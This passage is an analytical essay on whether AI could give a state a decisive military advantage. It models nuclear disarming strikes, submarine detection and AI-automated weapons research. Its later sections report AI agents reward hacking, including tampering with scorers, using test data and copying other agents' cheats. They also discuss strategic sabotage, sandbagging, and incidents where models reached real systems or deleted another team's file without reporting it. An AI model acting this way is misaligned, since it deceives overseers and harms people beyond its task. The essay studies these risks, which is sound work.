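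Supporters of the idea of a decisive lead can reply that the lead doesn't have to last. In a crisis, a state might need to read its rival's orders for only a week, or disrupt its communications for a day. In 1942 American code-breakers read enough of a Japanese naval code to learn that a fleet was heading for Midway, and the US Navy ambushed the fleet and sank four aircraft carriers. Japan had changed the code days before the battle, but the Americans had already learned of the plan.

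Software attacks can open a similar window. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, run by the American company Viasat. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany, which the hackers had little reason to want.

Both cases only partly support the reply. The opportunity at Midway was useful because American carriers were there to exploit it, and the war went on for another three years. Ukraine kept fighting after it lost communications on the first morning.

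To impose its will on a great power in this way, a state would need many of its rival's systems to fail together at a time of its choosing, and it would have to know beforehand that they would. In a laboratory, an engineer can prove that a flaw exists in a copy of a server, but not that the rival still runs the same version or has no backup. Rehearsing the attack on the real network would risk revealing the flaw. So a government would have tested evidence about each flaw, but it would be risking a war mostly on guesswork about their combined effect.

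Even an uncertain window of advantage could make a crisis more dangerous. Pruet and colleagues argue that the weaker side has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually, but a stronger reason to strike first if it expects its rival to gain a sudden, decisive lead. A breakthrough in a small data centre may be almost impossible for outsiders to detect, so a rival could fear a lead that did not exist. They add that compromised communications raise the risk of forged messages and misperception, which would be most dangerous if they affected orders about nuclear weapons.

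A state needs good tests and a secure laboratory to benefit from AI that finds software flaws and weak codes, but it doesn't need the AI to be aligned. The model's mistakes mostly waste testing time. Its correct answers are more dangerous because a thief or a disloyal model could pass them to an enemy, so AI companies have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their strongest models. An AI agent inside a rival's network needs much closer supervision, since its errors can ruin an operation or widen a conflict. Better AI would reduce those errors, but it would not stop rivals from fixing their systems or finding the same flaws.

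## A disarming strike on an enemy's nuclear forces

A state that had broken its rival's codes and crashed its networks would still face the rival's nuclear weapons. To impose its will on another great power, it would have to destroy those weapons, shoot them down in flight or stop anyone from ordering their launch. AI might help with each. But the attacker would get only one attempt, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city, so error rates that an army accepts in a thousand-dollar drone would be disastrous in this strike.

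### Why retaliation is the barrier

A nuclear state is very hard to conquer while it keeps a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Nikita Lalwani, who writes on AI and nuclear deterrence, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that fear of retaliation has always made it hard for states to fully impose their political preferences on nuclear-armed rivals. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit second-strike capability with helping to keep the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war.

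In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains that nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, so a small state can hold off a very large one. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon compares conflicts before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

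This greatly limits what the drone armies in Aschenbrenner's forecast could achieve. They might win a battle for an island or a border province, and Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take marginal territory. But a state that sent its army to Moscow or Beijing would risk nuclear strikes on its own cities. Pimpale, who proposed the test for world domination described in the first section, writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. This condition is demanding because even if the United States disarmed China, it would still have to deal with Russia.

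### Where AI could help an attacker

Nuclear powers keep their weapons in several places so that no single attack can reach them all. Rivals know where missile silos are, but submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive mainly because nobody can find them, so better detection would harm deterrence most. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) of a "transparent ocean" that would reveal nuclear submarines, and of AI that could pinpoint mobile launchers.

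*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. They could follow trucks on land and, in some conditions, detect the surface wake of a moving submarine. Other satellites would fire laser pulses into the sea to find submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones would then trail them. He also suggests placing tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop missiles that escaped the strike, a larger version of a 1980s plan that the United States dropped because of its cost.

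The attacker could also target the command system, the people and networks that transmit the order to launch. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*, a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, describes this as perhaps the most plausible route. AI can't make a missile reach a command bunker 700 metres underground, but hackers might get into the networks that connect the bunker to the weapons. Even a temporary delay might give the attacker time to finish destroying the launchers and submarines.

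None of these systems needs goals of its own. One program would sort radar images, another would steer an interceptor and a third would look for flaws in software, while people chose the date and gave the order. So a state could do all of this with AI that nobody had aligned in any deep sense, but the strike would require far more reliability than any weapon described so far.

### Twenty launchers

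Suppose a rival has 20 mobile launchers and the attacker must destroy every one. If each weapon works 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, one weapon per launcher gives a 12 per cent chance of destroying all 20 (0.9^20). With two weapons per launcher, a launcher survives only if both fail, so the chance of destroying each one rises to 99 per cent and the chance of destroying all 20 rises to 82 per cent. With three, the chance of destroying all 20 is 98 per cent. As long as failures are independent, an army can make up for unreliable weapons by buying more of them, as it can with drones.

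The weapons also have to be aimed at the right places. If the AI locates each launcher correctly 95 per cent of the time, the chance that it has located all 20 is 36 per cent. Extra weapons cannot raise the chance of destroying all 20 above that, because they fall on the same wrong spots. On average one launcher survives. There is a 38 per cent chance that exactly one survives and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 20, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.7 per cent against each launcher, counting both location and destruction. Against 100 launchers, the rate would have to be about 99.95 per cent.

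These figures assume that each error happens independently of the others. But a single cause, such as jammed satellites, a faulty software update or a type of camouflage absent from the model's training data, could spoil the whole attack. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the chance of complete success can't exceed 95 per cent, even with perfect weapons and exact target locations. A government that wanted to be 99 per cent sure of success would have to bring that risk below 1 per cent.

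| Weapons per launcher | All launchers located | All located, 5% shared failure | Each located 95% of the time | Each located 95% of the time, 5% shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Two | 82% | 78% | 29% | 28% |
| Three | 98% | 93% | 35% | 33% |
| No limit | 100% | 95% | 36% | 34% |

*Chance of destroying all 20 launchers when each weapon works 90 per cent of the time.*

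Shared errors are not always worse for the attacker. An AI that misplaces each of 20 launchers independently 5 per cent of the time leaves one launcher on average, as does an AI that is right about all 20 in 95 per cent of cases and wrong about all 20 in the rest. The second AI gives a 95 per cent chance of complete success, against 36 per cent for the first, but when it fails the rival still has its entire force and has just come under nuclear attack.

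Missile defence changes the odds more than extra weapons do. If interceptors stop 90 per cent of the missiles launched, and each launcher carries one missile with one warhead, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 36 per cent to about 90. The best argument for taking a disarming strike seriously is that several imperfect systems in sequence can do what no single one could. If each missile carries three warheads, and interceptors have the same chance of stopping each one, the figure drops to about 76 per cent. The gain also depends on the interceptors failing for different reasons from the search for launchers, which is doubtful if both rely on the same satellites.

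A leader might accept a 90 per cent chance of success, but that would still leave a one in ten chance of losing at least one city in a war the leader had chosen to start.

### Tests that nobody can run

A government would need nearly 1,200 realistic trials in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that its system had the 99.7 per cent success rate needed against each launcher. It could run some of these trials by hunting its own launchers on a test range, or by predicting where a rival's launchers would be and checking the predictions against later photographs. But a rival sends its mobile launchers out of their bases when it expects trouble, so any success in peacetime would be against launchers that were behaving differently than they would in a crisis.

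Fearon contrasts a disarming strike with running a national air traffic system, which is also very complicated but which people can observe every day. The strike would happen once and involve thousands of uncertain steps, many of which depend on hardware such as sensors and missiles. He doesn't see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance that all of them would work. A simulation would help only to the extent that its assumptions were true, and nobody can check its assumptions about the enemy.

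Attacks on command networks are even harder to rehearse, because a trial on a live nuclear network could accidentally start a nuclear war, as *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)* notes. The attacker would have to rely on an untested guess about its rival's most closely guarded network.

The rival would also try to make the system fail. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects advanced military AI to have blind spots, because current systems solve hard problems but also make unexpected basic mistakes, and a motivated enemy would look for them. Decoys are the cheapest way to make the system fail. Suppose the 20 launchers stand among 80 dummies. If the AI can't tell them apart, the attacker can still strike all 100, but at three weapons each it needs 300 weapons instead of 60. That is expensive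 but possible for a rich state.

The reverse trick is more dangerous to the attacker. If the rival can make a real launcher look like a dummy or an ordinary lorry, the AI will leave it off the list with high confidence, and the attacker will not fire at it. Once the rival learns which features the model relies on, it can disguise every launcher the same way. The 5 per cent shared failure in the table would then be far too low, and the attacker would have no sign of this before the strike.

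### Searching for submarines

China, Russia and the United States all keep nuclear missiles on submarines, and a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads. The evidence so far suggests that AI will not expose these submarines soon. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies in this debate and found that only one can improve detection. That technology is AI that processes signals from passive sonar, which listens for a submarine without sending out sound. He judged the gain incremental and thought it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines would appear in the coming decades.

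*Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (Sanchez), an earlier summary of the work, gives reasons for rejecting the other technologies. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the problems that currently limit detection. Satellites and lasers, which Pimpale relies on, would need advances far beyond what looks plausible, so Sanchez and Pimpale disagree directly about physics and engineering. Pimpale would reply that AI could produce those advances, but he cites detection under favourable conditions, such as clear weather or a moving submarine. An attacker needs to know where every submarine is at one chosen moment, whatever the weather. However, Sanchez worked from unclassified research, and a navy with a better method would keep it secret.

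Others are more confident that the ocean will become transparent. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's in London, writes that submarines will no longer move unseen, and Asia Times reports that he expects this by the mid-2030s. Asia Times also describes Chinese articles, possibly published with state approval, that say an AI system cuts the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, noted that this would take many connected layers of sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds. Western experts quoted by DW, the German broadcaster, doubt that the system is an immediate threat.

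Even if the Chinese figure were true, it would not amount to a disarming strike. If ten missile submarines were at sea and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of surviving, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one survived.

Horowitz (2026), the former Pentagon official, told a congressional commission in March that China could build extensive seabed sensors inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands off its coast that includes Taiwan. These would make it harder for Western navies to operate there, but American missile submarines can fire from the open ocean thousands of kilometres away. The sensors might help China more by protecting its own missile submarines. Stefanick (2025) points out that the technology for tracking an enemy's missile submarines can also protect one's own.

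### Searching for mobile launchers in Iran

The war on Iran is the best recent evidence about mobile launchers. American forces had advantages that they would not have over Russia or China, including command of the air, weeks to search and a targeting system that could process thousands of sites. In *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability*, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN in April that roughly half of Iran's launchers were intact after five weeks of strikes on more than 12,300 targets. Iran had spent decades building tunnels and had some success in firing and moving before anyone could strike back. It also used decoys, according to New York Times reporting relayed in i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*.

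By May, a month after a ceasefire, the estimate of Iran's surviving mobile launchers had risen to about 75 per cent of the prewar number, according to an American official cited in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026). Iran had reopened almost all of its underground storage.

Some of Iran's missile sites survived even though American forces had found them. According to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), American commanders often chose to seal tunnel entrances rather than try to destroy the sites, because they were short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to save some for possible wars with China and North Korea. An attacker with nuclear weapons would have had less trouble with the tunnels, and would have struck all at once, giving the launchers no time to move between attacks. So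 the Iranian figures don't show how well a surprise nuclear strike would work, though they do show that good targeting software and a great many bombs were not enough against a weaker state that had prepared.

The disputes over counting may be more important. In April, American intelligence said about half of the launchers were intact, but Israeli officials said 20 to 25 per cent were operational, partly because they left out launchers trapped underground. In November, American officials still put Iran's missile stock between 1,500 and 2,500, or 60 to 100 per cent of the roughly 2,500 it had before the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said such estimates could be "extremely low confidence" even with all the classified information.

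The calculation for 20 launchers assumes that the attacker knows about all of them. If there are 22, destroying the 20 it knows about still fails to disarm the enemy.

Defense Secretary Hegseth said in March that Iranian missile attacks had fallen 90 per cent since the start of the war. In a conventional war that is a great success, because each missile that isn't fired means less damage to a base or a city. But the same reduction would still leave a nuclear rival with 200 missiles able to fire 20 of them.

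Older evidence supports the same conclusion. In 1991 coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, but a later survey for the US Air Force found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed a single launcher rather than a decoy or a similar-looking truck. Sensors are far better now, so the 1991 result is a poor guide to the future.

### Whether countermeasures would hold

Fearon argues that a worried rival has many ways to restore its deterrent, including some that need no advanced AI. It could add decoys or move its forces at random, which no AI could predict. It could isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. If missile submarines became easy to find at sea, it could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow. If missile defences became very good,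 it could use weapons that fly unpredictable paths or do not fly at all. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. A desperate state could even smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance.

Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist for the stronger claim that no computer, however advanced, could solve the problem of combining the data from all the sensors. Results of this kind usually concern the hardest cases, though, so the claim probably depends on the defender continuing to create such cases by adding decoys and moving its forces often.

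In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a state that relies on interceptors runs out of money first. He expects AI to cut the cost of designing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s for whichever country leads. If the leader's interceptors fell to $100,000 while the lagging country still paid $1 million per missile, each missile it added would cost ten times as much as the interceptor that stops it.

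Pimpale's example needs a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's cost, because a tenfold cut would only bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Automating desk work may not achieve even a tenfold cut. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, because the rest goes on production. Pimpale answers that production also contains a lot of engineering work, and that many parts are expensive only because companies make so few of them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand. Savings on some products could therefore be large, but this doesn't show that the cost of a whole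 fleet would fall tenfold.

Pimpale's cost argument is also weaker against decoys and lakes than against new silos. Dummy launchers are cheap, and the attacker has to look at every one.

Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest on speed. Fearon concedes that AI could improve an attacker's chances if the rival left its forces as they were, and that the pace of the rival's response would depend on politics and organisation. Decoys might take months, but a new class of submarine usually takes a decade or more. If the lead arrived within a year or two, as Aschenbrenner expects, the rival would have time only for the quick measures. Some of these are dangerous, such as missiles that crews programme in advance and cannot redirect after launch.

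The two sides disagree less about command systems. Fearon expects any disruption by hackers to be temporary, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons by force before the systems recovered. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that some states have systems meant to launch a retaliatory strike even after an attack on their command networks. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk of trying one. This middle position fits the evidence fairly well.

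### Frightening a rival into acting first

As with secret code-breaking, a rival might strike first because it feared a lead that did not exist. The fear would be greater here because the rival's nuclear deterrent would be at stake. In the collection that includes Fearon's chapter, Miles Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to attack if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent, and Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on leaders' expectations about AI than on the technology itself.

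The faults that should discourage the owner from attacking do little to reassure the rival, which can't see most of them. The rival can see new satellites, interceptors and underwater drones, but not the 5 per cent of launchers that the software misplaces, and it can't safely assume that such errors exist. If the owner announced that its system was unreliable, the rival would have good reason not to believe it.

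Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Mueller adds that China's leaders might not want to interfere with American AI if they expected to copy it soon.

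A frightened state could also prepare to launch its missiles faster instead of attacking. Pimpale expects nuclear powers to rely more on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming strike, before anything has landed. That protects the missiles from a disarming strike, but it means a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide and correctly judged that the system was wrong because he suspected a real attack would involve more missiles. A government that feared an AI-guided strike might leave less time, or no time, for such a judgement.

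A disarming strike would need little alignment, because people would decide when to attack and the AI would only find, track and hit targets. But the AI would have to be extraordinarily reliable, and its owner could not confirm that beforehand. For this use, ordinary faults such as brittleness and shared errors would remove most of the military gain, because a strike that would probably work is close to useless against a rival that could answer with even one missile. The owner would probably not attack if the system reported its uncertainty accurately, but could lose several cities by trusting a system that overstated its confidence. No test could tell the two kinds of system apart in time. Most of the danger would remain even if nobody ordered a strike, because the rival would have to plan for a system that worked.

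## Automated weapons research by AI that sometimes cheats

Research is one of the more forgiving uses for an AI that nobody fully trusts, because a laboratory can make thousands of attempts and keep only the ones that work. A disarming strike allows one attempt, so a single error can ruin it. Most claims of a decisive lead also begin with research. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, AI speeds up AI research, then weapons research, and robot armies come later. That forecast could fail if the automated researchers fake enough of their results.

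Weapons laboratories publish little about their use of AI, so most of the evidence comes from AI companies that use their own models to build better ones.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

The most thorough outside measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

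The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. But Anthropic's own figures broadly support the estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

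Doubling the pace of progress implies much more than a doubling of what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If each had contributed one unit of growth a year, the total was two units. To double that to four while computing power still adds one, methods must add three, which means improving three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress on methods rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.

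Cotra assumes methods must become two to three times better, which would take four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times the labour.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to support this, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited research showing that people judge such speed-ups poorly. Kwa (2026) made a more cautious estimate, starting from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Because coding is only part of research, Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, and some METR colleagues dispute even that.

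Computing power for experiments is scarce, so AI could also help by choosing better experiments. In Cotra's simple model, a laboratory that got twice as much out of its chips would improve its methods about 1.4 times as fast, even without extra labour.

Automated research produces a lead only if rivals do not speed up too. If a developer works at twice the old pace for a year while its rival keeps to the old pace, the developer gains a year of progress on its rival. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years might be decisive. A rival with similar models would cancel most of that gain.

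### How training teaches a model to cheat

Reward hacking, like the robotic arm's false grasp, can arise in training without anyone intending it. An automatic checker scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the attempts that scored well. A cheat that passes the check therefore earns as much reward as honest work.

The difficulty of the task strongly affects how much training favours cheating. Suppose one attempt in 100 cheats and always passes, while honest attempts pass one time in five. Of 100 attempts, about 21 earn a reward and one of those is a cheat, so cheats are 1 per cent of attempts but nearly 5 per cent of the rewarded ones. If each round of training moved the model all the way to the mix of rewarded attempts, the share of cheats would rise from 1 per cent to 5, then 20, then 56 per cent in three rounds. If honest attempts passed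 nine times in ten, it would reach only 1.4 per cent. Real training moves in smaller steps, and developers remove cheats that they notice. Still, training favours cheating most where honest success is rare, as it is likely to be in research beyond human ability.

杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes agents cheating in research by rewriting the code that evaluates them, taking data from the test set, or reporting only the runs that came out well. An agent that has seen the test data can score very well and then fail on anything new. In a weapons laboratory, for example, a program for spotting mobile launchers could have memorised the photographs used to test it.

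Researchers at Meta collected 169 records of AI research agents at work, 41 with cheats that arose naturally and 128 with cheats the researchers inserted. The records averaged 264 commands, and typically only one was a cheat. The researchers asked leading models to find the cheats. They scored the models out of 100, penalising both missed cheats and false alarms. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65, and all but one of the others scored below 53.

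Cheating also misleads users about how good their AI is. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited each of the 1,518 attempts by hand or machine. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer in the testing system's files. A cyber command that trusted the pass rate would expect about 60 per cent more successes than it got against real enemy networks, which have no published solutions.

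METR's estimate has a similar weakness. It relies partly on benchmark scores, which would overstate progress if newer models cheated more. METR also saw other evidence, which outsiders can't examine.

### How many false results get through

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The testers count an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

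OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, so rates can differ widely between models from the same company.

The effect of these rates on research would depend on testing. The table below shows 1,000 results from each model, on the assumption that every cheat produces a false result and every honest result is correct and passes. The last two columns give the share of accepted results that are false, first if tests catch 90 per cent of fakes and then if they catch half.

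| Model | Cheating rate | Honest results | Fakes that pass (90% caught) | False share (90% caught) | False share (50% caught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 992 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 959 | 4 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 920 | 8 | 0.9% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 491 | 51 | 9% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 372 | 63 | 14% | 46% |

With good tests, even a model that cheats half the time is useful. Its owner gets 491 sound results instead of 1,000, and could ask for another 1,000 the next day if computing power allows. False results that pass the tests are more of a problem when results build on each other. If a design depends on 20 accepted results and the errors are independent, a 0.4 per cent false share gives about an 8 per cent chance that at least one is false. At 9 per cent, the chance is about 86 per cent. A second test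 that caught 90 per cent of the remaining fakes would cut the false share for Grok 4.7 to about 1 per cent, if the two tests did not have the same blind spots.

These figures could be too low. A test that catches 90 per cent of fakes may be hard to build, given how poorly models found the cheats in Meta's records. Rerunning the experiment on data the agent has never seen is a better method than searching the records. Measured cheating rates also vary widely between audits. Earlier audits of hacking benchmarks found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and in 3.4 per cent of successful attempts, whereas Kouremetis found it in 37.1 per cent of passes. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its own counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

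Measured cheating rates could also be too high, because some apparent cheating may come from misunderstood instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that a test would measure "your ability to play chess", and Astra used a chess program in all 20 games without saying so. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", Astra did not use the program in any of five further games. Five games are too few to be conclusive, and clear rules do not always work. Kouremetis found that a strict warning cut the average rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with the warning.

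The table's assumption of independence is its most doubtful part. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, that could see each other's work. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, including agents that rarely did so alone. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems.

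An automated laboratory would consist of many such agents reading each other's work, and they can pick up cheating from each other. Its cheating rate could therefore be far higher than that of the same model working alone. Its false results would also tend to come in clusters, with whole branches of research relying on the same trick. As in the fleet of identical drones, many units could share one fault, but the agents need not start out with it.

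### When the errors are deliberate

Testing works against an AI that cheats to get a high score, because the AI isn't trying to make particular results false. An AI trying to make its owner's weapons fail would do most of its work soundly, falsify the few results that mattered and design the errors to pass the tests it expected.

At the table's 4.1 per cent cheating rate, about four fakes survive among 1,000 results, scattered more or less at random. If ten of the 1,000 results are critical to a weapon, there is about a 4 per cent chance that any of the four fakes is among them. A saboteur that falsified four results would put all of them among the ten. An auditor who counted errors would find the same total in both cases. More testing of the same sort would not help, because the saboteur's errors would be in conditions the tests do not cover. For example, a seeker that fails only against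 one kind of enemy radar would pass any trial that lacked that radar.

An AI could also sabotage research by doing slightly poor work. "Sandbagging" is deliberate underperformance, and "diffuse" sandbagging is spread over many small tasks, none of which looks suspicious alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats diffuse sandbagging as a separate threat, and judges that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent it from causing a catastrophe. A military is more likely to lose time. If its AI held back while a rival's programme ran at full speed, the military could lose its lead without ever seeing a failure.

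The best outside judgement of whether current models would do any of this is in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. They examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

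In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

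This gives little reassurance to a state hoping to win a decisive lead. The main reason for calm was that the models were not capable enough to do great harm, but a decisive lead requires models that are. According to The Decoder, the British institute warned that cheating could do more damage as models become more capable, even if they cheat at the same rate.

### What the faults have cost so far

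Some faults have already wasted time and made tests less realistic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

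After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of model activity for similar cases. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and the company found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and no longer does so by default.

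Safer tests are also less informative, because a model tested without internet access is harder to predict once it has that access, which an agent for cyber operations would need.

None of this has visibly slowed the research. METR's doubling covers the year in which nearly all these incidents took place, and its staff found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's figures to mean that AI that improves itself without human help may be less than a year away. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Both conclusions extrapolate from a short trend, measured largely on tasks with clear answers, to work that may not have them. Even so, they make it hard to argue that cheating and disobedience have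 slowed the leading developers much so far.

One reason may be that a company can use a model in its laboratory without releasing it. Mowshowitz points out that counting Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9, so some of the fastest progress is in models the public has not seen. Keeping models inside the laboratory is close to Aschenbrenner's fallback of isolating superintelligent systems and deploying only what they invent. A state that did this could continue weapons research with a model it would not trust in a weapon.

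The arrangement removes fewer dangers than it seems to. Anthropic argues in its risk report that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that models were doing a growing share of the work of creating their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. Developers who slowed down would give up part of the next advance, a much bigger loss than less realistic tests.

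### Where tests are slow

An untrusted AI researcher is most useful in fields where a test takes minutes. Software is one such field, as proofs and working exploits showed, though ordinary code is a less clear case. METR's *Notes* include a March study in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. A program can give the right answers and still be badly written or hard to maintain. AI research is nearly as easy to check, though rerunning a training method takes chip time.

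Results in materials research are harder to check. In 2023 an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Software planned the recipes and identified the products from their X-ray patterns. The following year, chemists who re-examined the patterns argued that none of the compounds was new. The robots had mixed and heated real powders, but the automated identification of the products was unreliable. People needed months to find the problem, and a laboratory that makes compounds faster than experts can examine them would build up a backlog of doubtful ones.

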